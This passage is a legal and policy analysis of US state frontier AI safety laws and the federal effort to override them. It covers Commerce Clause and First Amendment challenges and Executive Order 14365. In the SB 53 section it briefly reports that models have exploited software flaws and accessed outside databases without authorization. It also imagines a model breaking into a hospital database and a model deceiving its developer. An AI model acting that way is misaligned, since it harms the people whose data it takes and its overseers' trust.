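Lawyers disagree about how well the three acts fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds a common regulatory model, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois adds to an "emerging patchwork". The acts mostly support the first reading. Complying with one state's act never requires breaking another's, so a company that meets the strictest version of each duty complies with all three.

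A large developer could write one framework, detailed enough for New York, and post it on its website. One transparency report per release would be enough if its risk summaries were machine-readable, as Illinois requires. Incident reports need the same basic facts everywhere, so a company could write one within 72 hours and send it to all the agencies. The quarterly summaries of internal risk are also the same everywhere, and the ownership statements require the same information in New York and Illinois. The additional requirements are the Illinois audit, the whistleblower procedures in California and Illinois, and the fees.

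George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere they operate, which would make the three laws a national standard in practice. This is almost certain for documents on a public website, because a framework published to comply with New York's law can also be read in Texas.

But while all three acts let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, none accepts an equivalent standard from another state. A developer that reported an incident to Illinois would still have to report it to California and New York, which is a minor inconvenience. The federal clauses also differ. In California and New York they cover only incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of the report. The Illinois clause would excuse a company from the whole act, but only if the federal law also required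 independent audits. If Congress copied California's SB 53 exactly and left state law alone, developers would still need independent audits under the Illinois act.

The laws could also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider federal and international thresholds, but the act doesn't mention other states' thresholds. The agencies in New York and Illinois will make their own recommendations. If California replaced the 10^26 threshold and the others kept it, the three laws might cover different models.

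There are good reasons to replace the compute-based definition. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition regulates fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses some dangerous ones. All three acts exempt any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, whatever it can do. The California legislature acknowledged in its act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then have to pass another law.

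Two of the acts limit local authority, which seems at odds with the states' complaints about Washington. California overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both legislatures seem to have agreed with the industry that one company should not have to answer to many rule makers, but they disagreed with it about which government should make the rules.

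### What the companies had asked for

SB 53 is closer to what Anthropic wanted in 2024 than to SB 1047. Companies write their own protocols, the state penalizes missing or dishonest ones, and the deadline for reporting incidents is the 15 days Anthropic requested. But SB 53 leaves out the other half of Anthropic's plan, shared liability for a developer whose defective protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This is an important omission because Anthropic had offered that liability as the reason the state could leave the protocols to the companies.

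In 2025, while legislators were working on the new bills, Anthropic published its *Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules, reports that Anthropic offered it to legislators as a model for federal, state or international law that would apply only to the largest developers. CSIS was surprised that the proposal had no measures to protect model weights, since almost every other framework it examined included them.

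Audits were the hardest duty to pass. New York's original bill required them, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and deleted it before the final vote. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York also omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. CSIS links such changes to the influence of AI companies and others on state legislators. The duties that survived are mostly ones that leading companies already said they performed, and the California act's findings say this about the published frameworks. Brookings describes California as choosing transparency and disclosure over control or capability restrictions.

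In 2024 OpenAI objected to states regulating frontier safety at all, so a milder state law doesn't resolve its objection. The clauses that accept federal standards partly do, since a company could report its incidents to the federal government under rules that California had approved. But these clauses have no effect until there is a federal standard that a state agency considers equivalent.

Groups that usually oppose AI regulation have divided over these laws. The R Street Institute put the RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst state AI policies. The American Enterprise Institute, where Will Rinehart had defended the 2025 moratorium, published a much more favorable report in October 2026, John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Bailey's argument is also the best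 answer to the complaint that these laws are weak, because specific tests written into a statute in 2025 would probably have been out of date by the time anyone had to run them.

### SB 53 in its first year

California's act has been in force since January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymized summary of incident reports is due in January 2027, as are the attorney general's summary of whistleblower reports and the first review of the act's definitions. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so for now outsiders can judge the act mainly by the documents that companies post.

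Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, uses xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as his example of what can go wrong under SB 53. He writes that xAI complies with the act even though its published framework describes its safety practices only in cursory, general terms. Musk often warns in public that superintelligence could threaten human existence, so the company presumably considers the subject important. Bullock supports the act's light touch but sees no realistic way under it to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors typically do.

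The penalty clause may make this worse. Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will test every new model for help with pathogens before release, and another promises to assess biological risk "as appropriate". If both release a model without any biological testing, the first has broken its own framework and could owe the state $1 million, while the second can argue that it kept its promise. Both companies would then have a reason to make vaguer promises in future.

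Publication puts mild pressure on companies to write detailed frameworks. Customers, journalists and employees can see whose framework is thin, as Bullock did. The act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company cannot make up for a vague framework with false assurances elsewhere. Whether this is enough probably depends on how much a company cares about its reputation for safety, and xAI's framework suggests that some do not care very much.

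*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more hopeful and treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. The report adds that dangers that were hypothetical when the act passed are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

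SB 53 would miss many such events. If a model broke into a hospital's database and copied the records, and the developer stopped it the same day, nobody would have died or suffered bodily injury and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. This is a serious gap in a law meant to collect evidence, because small failures are the ones that come early enough to learn from. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, strengthen the system of outside evaluation, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

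### What a state can check

Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. But the law gives no agency the power to set a minimum. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that accept a federal reporting standard, and the Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The state could publish guidance that companies are free to ignore, or the attorney general could sue and ask a court to rule that a framework with very little detail does not "describe" anything. Otherwise, the legislature would have to amend the law.

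Bullock makes a broader argument about the audits in the Illinois act. The act gives the state no explicit power to write rules for them, so the only standards are phrases in the statute, such as "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence". When the legislature wrote those words, there were no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI companies comparable to those for financial accounts. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, until only the fear of a later lawsuit keeps a company from hiring one that approves everything.

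The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a company that dislikes one year's report from hiring another auditor the next year. Public companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but after Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress created a federal board in 2002 to inspect those auditors. Illinois has no such board, and its act entitles the state only to a copy of the audit report with the company's redactions.

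Still, a weak audit may be better than none. An auditor has to sign the report, describe the method, and list any material deviations, and a false report could be embarrassing or expensive after an accident. Bullock calls the Illinois provisions well designed and attributes the audits' weakness to the limits of what any state government can do. He thinks the federal government has far more capacity for complicated regulation, and that the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for frameworks and license the auditors under a draft bill that members of Congress released in June 2026. He concedes that this depends on a department whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Such a department might do less than a smaller agency that is committed to the work.

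States may be limited more by a lack of staff than by a lack of legal powers. OpenAI's Jason Kwon warned in 2024 that states would compete for a small pool of experts, and AI companies hire from the same pool. Since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, to OpenAI.

New York is the best placed of the three to supervise developers. Its Department of Financial Services already supervises large banks and insurers, the developers will pay for the new office, and the act lets the office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could define what "in detail" means, and a framework that passes in California might then fail in New York from January 2027. Bullock acknowledges this possibility but doubts it will have much effect. He thinks practical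 and constitutional limits may keep a New York financial regulator from supervising software companies in California as closely as the Commerce Department could.

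## Whether the Constitution already limits state laws on AI developers

After the moratorium failed in July 2025, lawyers for the AI industry argued that courts could strike down state rules on AI development without an act of Congress. Their main argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. An argument based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak, has had more success in court, though mostly in cases about social media and greenhouse gases.

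### Three limits on state law

The Supreme Court has held that Congress's power over interstate trade implicitly bars states from obstructing that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. The Court has developed three versions of this limit.

The firmest limit forbids a state to favor its own businesses over outsiders. In the 1930s, New York guaranteed its own dairy farmers a minimum price for milk and barred out-of-state farmers from selling milk there for less. The Supreme Court struck the law down.

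Another test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), applies to laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike but burden interstate trade. The case concerned an Arizona order that growers pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, even if they could do it more efficiently elsewhere. Under the test, a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Because the burden must be clearly excessive, the test favors the state in close cases.

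The ban on extraterritorial rules stops a state from controlling business that takes place wholly outside its borders. In 1989 the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer companies affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. Under that law, a brewer considering a discount in Massachusetts had to take Connecticut's rule into account. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the Court has not applied this test in recent decades, and commentators and lower courts doubt that it adds much to the other two tests.

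Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* points out that the main state AI laws apply equally to local and out-of-state companies. Challengers therefore have to argue that the laws burden interstate commerce excessively or regulate conduct outside the state. The Supreme Court considered both arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a case about California's restrictions on pork sales.

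### The pork case

California's Proposition 12 bans the in-state sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that it controlled farming in other states and failed the Pike test. The trial court dismissed the suit before hearing any evidence.

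The farm groups lost on both points in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that no "almost per se" rule bars state laws with practical effects outside the state, since virtually every state law has some. He read the milk and beer cases as being about protectionism.

The justices split on the Pike test:

| Justices | Did the farm groups plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the law's benefits? | Should the suit continue? |
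|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), five justices saw a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought a court could weigh that burden against the law's benefits. Only four thought both, so the farm groups lost. The Pike test, which calls for that weighing, survived, and a challenger with a stronger case could still win. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that a court cannot compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral views about how pigs are treated. She might vote differently if a law's burdens and benefits were both financial.

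Less remains of the ban on extraterritorial rules. A memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network (2025), an industry group, concedes that out-of-state effects alone will not invalidate a law, and that it is unclear what else might. It also cites a footnote in *Ross* that leaves room for challenges based on the territorial limits of state power, even where the dormant Commerce Clause does not apply. Mason and Knoll (2024), in *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, treat the ban as a principle about what states owe one another. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* describes little agreement on which clause of the Constitution the ban comes from.

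Some lower courts still enforce it. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on the prices that drug makers charged wholesalers. The law applied even to sales outside the state, as long as the drug eventually reached a patient in Minnesota.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case against the RAISE Act

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) applied these tests to New York's RAISE Act in September 2025, before the governor had signed it. Perault and Ramaswamy object to laws like it because the costs fall largely outside the state and, in their view, residents get little in return.

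The act covered models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A company could train a model in Washington State, have no contracts with anyone in New York, and still be covered because a customer's customer used the model there. The act would also have required a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety work done entirely in that city.

They doubt the act would make New Yorkers any safer. It required protocols, tests and disclosures, and they argue that a malicious developer could meet these requirements and still release something harmful. Requiring small companies to study catastrophic risks might also draw staff away from more ordinary safety problems.

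Perault and Ramaswamy rely most on *Ross* when they discuss the choices open to a company. A pork producer could follow California's rule everywhere, set aside some of its pigs for California, or stop selling there. They argue that AI developers have none of these ways to limit their costs. In their view, developers cannot keep a model out of one state or publish a safety protocol that applies only to New York, and they often cannot pass on the cost because many AI products are free.

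Perault and Ramaswamy misread the vote in *Ross* in a way that weakens their own argument. They write that a majority found the burden too small, but only four justices did. They also write that the four dissenters would have invalidated Proposition 12, but the dissenters could only have sent the case back to the lower courts.

A bigger problem is that much of their argument is about startups, and the RAISE Act's threshold depended on the cost of training, so a startup below it would have had no duties. Their most worrying example was a possible New York lawsuit that would stop a small developer in Washington State from releasing an open model anywhere. The 2026 rewrite removed that possibility and exempted startups from the main duties.

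### Replies from legal scholars

Replies to the industry's theory have focused on whether companies are really unable to treat states differently. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the theory relies on outdated assumptions about technology, because online platforms can now adjust their products to each state's law. It finds that recent Supreme Court decisions increasingly recognize this. For example, Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI's chatbot had already changed in Minnesota before a judge ruled on a state ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A federal appeals court has put that law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, but the change still shows that a company can adjust its product for one state.

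It does not fully answer Perault and Ramaswamy's argument, though. A company can switch off an image feature in one state, but it cannot vary how carefully it trains a model from state to state. Whether that matters depends on what the law requires, and a law that mostly requires documents imposes very little that a company would want to confine to one state.

Critics of state AI laws also disagree about how much existing doctrine helps them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) calls *Ross* a sign of a "significant retreat" by the courts. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that *Ross* should not settle the question because AI affects interstate commerce and speech far more than pork does. In the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Kevin Frazier of the University of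 Texas proposes an additional test, in which a court would ask whether a state law obstructs the national market that the Constitution set up before weighing the law's burdens. Frazier finds the idea in older cases on railroads, milk and trucking. There would be less need for a new test if the Pike test clearly defeated laws like the RAISE Act.

Frazier has also told a16z that legislators exceed their authority once they admit to standing in for Congress. Scott Wiener came close to such an admission when he said California should lead on AI because Congress had a poor record. But the motive courts look for under the dormant Commerce Clause is protecting local business. Many pork producers had unsuccessfully urged Congress to override Proposition 12, and the Court did not treat that as a reason to strike it down.

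### The test applied to SB 53

No court has decided whether SB 53 violates the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI used the doctrine to challenge Colorado's 2024 act, but the company and the state agreed to suspend enforcement before a court ruled, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

A court would first ask whether California's law discriminates against out-of-state companies, and would find that it does not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so much of the cost falls on local companies. In the pork case, the cost fell mostly on out-of-state producers. The difference matters because local companies can defend themselves in the legislature, as they did in 2024 and 2025.

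A court would then look at the burden. Suppose SB 53 covers ten large developers and each spends $5 million a year on its framework, reports and staff. The total would be $50 million a year, and $5 million is 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. In *Ross*, the dissenters considered an estimated cost increase of 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million in all. The actual total for SB 53 is probably lower than $50 million, since the leading developers were already publishing similar documents. Customers in other states might pay slightly more for a subscription, but SB 53 does not make companies change the product. Most state rules that have failed the Pike test would have forced trucks or trains to change their equipment to cross a state line.

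The benefit is much harder to estimate. Only local benefits count, and California has roughly an eighth of the country's population. If a catastrophe did $1 billion of damage spread evenly over the country, Californians would lose $125 million. SB 53 would have to prevent two such catastrophes every five years to be worth $50 million a year to Californians. But an epidemic that killed 100,000 Americans would kill about 12,500 Californians. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $125 billion, and SB 53 would be worth its cost if it lowered the annual chance of such an epidemic by 1 in 2,500.

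Nobody knows whether publishing safety frameworks lowers the chance by that much, or at all. Perault and Ramaswamy would say it doesn't. But a challenger has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive. A judge has no good way to reach that conclusion from numbers this uncertain, and Gorsuch and Barrett would probably refuse to weigh the burden against the benefit.

A developer that runs its models on its own servers can leave California by refusing customers there, though it would give up a huge market. A company based in the state would also have to move. Even then, SB 53 might still apply, because it does not require any connection to California, though a court would probably read in that requirement rather than strike down the whole law. Serving California separately makes little sense when compliance means posting a document on a website, since the document costs the same to write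 for one state as for fifty.

The extraterritoriality argument is no stronger. SB 53 requires companies to describe training and testing that may take place in Texas and to follow the frameworks they publish, but each company decides what to promise in its framework. Unlike Minnesota's drug law, which fixed the price of sales between companies that might both be in other states, SB 53 doesn't set the terms of any sale. It would probably survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

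### An open-model developer with no presence in the state

A hypothetical 15-person company in Vermont has $2 million in revenue and no customers or staff in California. It trains models and publishes the weights for anyone to download.

SB 53 almost certainly does not apply to a developer this small, because few companies of its size can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations. If a donor gave it enough computing to cross that threshold, it would have only the act's lighter duties, which carry no fines. If the paperwork takes 40 hours a year at $150 an hour, it costs $6,000, which is too small a burden for the law to fail the Pike test.

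The company cannot withdraw from California, because it has no accounts there to close. It could write a license that forbids use in the state, but anyone could ignore it. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that this sets open developers apart from the pork producers.

California could answer that the Vermont company chose to publish its weights to the whole world. A court accepted similar reasoning when an association of online merchants challenged a Kentucky law that limited prices. Amazon made the merchants set one price for the whole country, so they argued that the law would force them to lower it everywhere. As The Volokh Conspiracy recounts, the court upheld the law because the effect on other states came from the way Amazon had set up its marketplace. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that open publishing is more than a company's preferred way of doing business, since both the Biden and Trump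 administrations have encouraged it. That is a good reason for Congress to protect open models, but it does not limit what a state may do in the meantime.

The Vermont company has a better territorial argument. It does no business in California and has no agreement with anyone there. If California sued it because a stranger in Fresno had downloaded the weights, the dispute would closely resemble the one the footnote in *Ross* left open. The company could also argue separately, under the Due Process Clause, that a California court has no power over it. A judge who accepted either argument could bar enforcement against this company without affecting the duties of OpenAI or Google.

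A state law that covered developers of any size, as Colorado's 2024 act did, would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it would affect many more companies, and their compliance costs might not be trivial.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

A law that requires a company to publish information regulates its speech, and how closely a court examines the law depends on the kind of speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, describes three standards.

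Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when the government dictates what someone must say. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985) and applies to required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most of these requirements survive.

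Until recently, courts usually reviewed leniently any law that required businesses to disclose facts. In 2018 the Supreme Court did not give that leniency to notices California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial too.

The leading decision on social media is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It concerned a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) reproduces much of the opinion. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech. But the law also made companies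 explain their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" in categories chosen by the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the law was probably unconstitutional. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a second Ninth Circuit ruling, against a law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and what they did to reduce them. The court objected that this forced businesses to give opinions about harmful content.

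The second law seems much like SB 53's rules on risk reports. Later cases have been more favorable to the states where the required information is factual. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Oregon's required disclosures about drug prices were commercial speech and rejected the drug makers' First Amendment claim.

The first ruling on AI came on March 4, 2026, when federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Bernal reasoned that the summaries help people compare AI products and so are probably commercial speech. But he declined to use the lenient standard, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. He also thought it was too early to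 tell whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

xAI appealed. At the hearing on November 18 the judges appeared skeptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate. They had not ruled by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes.

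The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, issued on November 9, is the closest guide so far to how SB 53 might fare. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court held that requirements to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and to publish a report on the financial risks of climate change, were probably unconstitutional. It said the risk report called for predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The vote was 2 to 1. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Bennett, dissenting in part, would have blocked all the emissions reporting because, in his view, information does not become commercial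 speech just by being useful to investors.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and predictions. A model's release date, languages and intended uses are facts about a product, like drug prices. A company could also state as a fact that a model helped untrained volunteers complete 12 of the 20 steps in a laboratory procedure. But a summary of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe is a prediction, and the company must use the state's definition of "catastrophic risk" to make it. xAI or another developer could argue that this requirement is equivalent to the climate risk report.

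California would have decent answers. A developer's assessment concerns its own product and usually rests on tests, whereas companies had to guess at future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations for the climate report. SB 53 also lets each company decide how to assess risk and conclude that there is very little. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to tie disclosures to products, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. SB 53 follows the last two recommendations fairly well and the first less well, so its risk summaries seem more likely to be struck down than its other disclosures.

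If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why it could not reach its goal without compelling speech. In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could regulate emissions directly. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate models directly, as SB 1047 would have done, which most of the industry fought in 2024. A rule requiring companies to test their models or protect the weights compels little speech, but it costs more to obey and would be easier to attack under the Pike test.

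The First Amendment also makes the laws harder to strengthen. If New York's new office responded to vague frameworks like xAI's by telling companies which dangers to discuss and what to conclude about them, it would move toward the kind of reporting that the Ninth Circuit rejected in *X Corp.* Requiring test results would be legally safer. The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same framework requirement could survive in one state and fail in another.

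## The administration's attempt to override state laws without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defense bill. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance difficult, especially for startups, and that some state laws make companies build ideological bias into their models. It calls on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress does, the order directs federal agencies to act against the state laws that the administration considers most onerous.

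Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not itself claim to preempt state law. Each agency had to rely on its existing powers, and states could sue if it exceeded them.

A draft that leaked in November attacked California's SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The signed version criticizes only Colorado's 2024 act. Bullock considered the change a minor win for people who worry about catastrophic risk, but he still thought the administration would probably target SB 53.

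### A task force to sue the states

Trump's order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up by internal memorandum on January 9, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Under the order, the task force could argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful on other grounds the attorney general identifies.

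This part of the order had the firmest legal basis, because the department can already ask a court to strike down an unconstitutional state law, but good arguments were hard to find. Bullock thought a dormant Commerce Clause challenge was unlikely to defeat the state laws on frontier developers. The preemption argument depends on federal regulations that conflict with the state ones, and there were hardly any federal AI regulations. Bullock also reasoned that a company could have challenged a plainly preempted law without the department's help, and he knew of no such lawsuit against the best-known state laws.

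Lawsuits are also a slow way to remove many laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, who supports federal authority over AI, noted in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that each suit can attack only one law and that the challenger has to prove the law unconstitutional.

### The list of "onerous" laws

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the onerous ones. At a minimum, the department had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The first description matches the administration's view of Colorado's act. The second could cover SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, if the department thought their disclosure rules violated the First Amendment.

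Publishing a list takes little legal authority because it changes nobody's legal duties, but the broadband condition and the instruction to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) both depended on this list. The department missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the list, the broadband notice and the Federal Trade Commission's policy statement, all due on the same day, had still not appeared. Jung found the list still unpublished on June 22.

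### The broadband money

Commerce also had to deny some broadband money to states on the list. The money comes from the $42.45 billion BEAD program, which Senator Cruz had also used in the 2025 moratorium. The order covered only "non-deployment" funds, which are left over after a state has paid to build its network. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, had withdrawn its approval of states' plans to spend those funds on other things.

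The condition put far more money at risk than the $500 million Cruz said was at stake under his moratorium. The order applied to any state with a law on the list, and the leftover money came to about $21 billion, or half the program.

It is unclear whether the administration can do this. Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money among the states and did not authorize NTIA to withhold it for unrelated reasons. To supply a connection, the order instructs Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a law requiring AI companies to publish safety documents would interfere with laying cable.

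A federal court in Rhode Island ruled similar conditions unlawful in November 2025, after the Transportation Department tried to make states cooperate with immigration enforcement in order to receive its grants. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Spending Clause, the source of Congress's power to attach conditions to federal money.

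The states would have a harder time with BEAD, though. The program's statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the usual law on agency procedure, and in suits brought under the statute, a court can overturn them essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state would have to persuade the court that its suit did not arise under the statute because NTIA had acted outside it. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but the exception is narrow.

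No state has had to make it yet, because NTIA has been holding back every state's leftover money. On September 3, 2026, the agency let states spend some of it on a new round of construction but postponed guidance on other uses. That later guidance would also have to name the states that lose money because of their AI laws, according to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). At the end of September, six senators from both parties complained about the delay (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). One of them represents New Hampshire, which had nearly $200 million waiting. In late November, Bamer reported that Nebraska had received about $57 million of an original $405 million and did not know whether the rest would come (*Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*).

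The funding threat was likely to matter most in states like Nebraska. Bullock quotes two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who said during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". Such a condition therefore puts the least pressure on the states with the strictest rules for developers.

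The order also told every federal agency, without setting a deadline, to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice about who gets the money. A state with a disfavored law would have to promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. Bullock expects most of these grants to be safe, since Congress did not create them to discourage AI laws, but some statutes may give an agency enough freedom to refuse a grant for almost any reason.

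### The Federal Communications Commission

The order directed the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding, within 90 days of the Commerce list, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets were SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Of the steps the order assigned to agencies, this came closest to replacing state rules on developers with a federal rule.

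The FCC would have had to base the standard on the Communications Act, which authorizes it to regulate telecommunications services. An AI model is not a telecommunications service, and the commission had never claimed significant authority over how companies develop AI. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said only that it was looking into the question. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, who studied the precedents and called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Supreme Court has also become less tolerant of agencies that find large new powers in old statutes, and its major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before deciding a matter of great economic or political importance.

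Under Biden, the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense, to try to make frontier developers report to the government. That was controversial too, and Bullock knows of no comparable authority that the FCC could use.

A federal disclosure standard would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which binds the federal government as well as the states. If the First Amendment bars California from requiring developers to predict the risk of catastrophe, it probably bars the FCC too. The commission has not had to address any of this, because the 90-day period could not start until Commerce published its list.

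### The Federal Trade Commission's statement on accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The order told the agency to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. It released a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31.

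In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that a company deceives its customers if it steers an AI system toward an ideological goal without telling them. It says a state law that makes companies do this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and gives Colorado as an example. Colorado had rewritten its act by then, but the statement's summary specifically mentions the "recently revised" version, so the rewrite had not satisfied the agency.

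Suppose a company sells employers a program that scores job applicants on how well they are likely to perform. The company notices that the program gives lower scores to people with career gaps, who are more often women, and removes that factor to comply with a state discrimination law. On the FTC's theory, if the new scores are less accurate and the company doesn't tell the employers, it has deceived them, because they think they are buying the most accurate prediction available.

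But the statement concedes that a company may avoid deception by telling customers truthfully what its model aims to do. The company in the example could comply with both laws by explaining in its product documentation that the scores ignore career gaps, and why. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5. That argument is weak, because a ban on deception has served its purpose when customers know the truth.

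Bullock had also pointed out months earlier that Colorado's original act covered only "unlawful" discrimination, so it could have required an untruthful output only if another valid law already did. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used Section 5 to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

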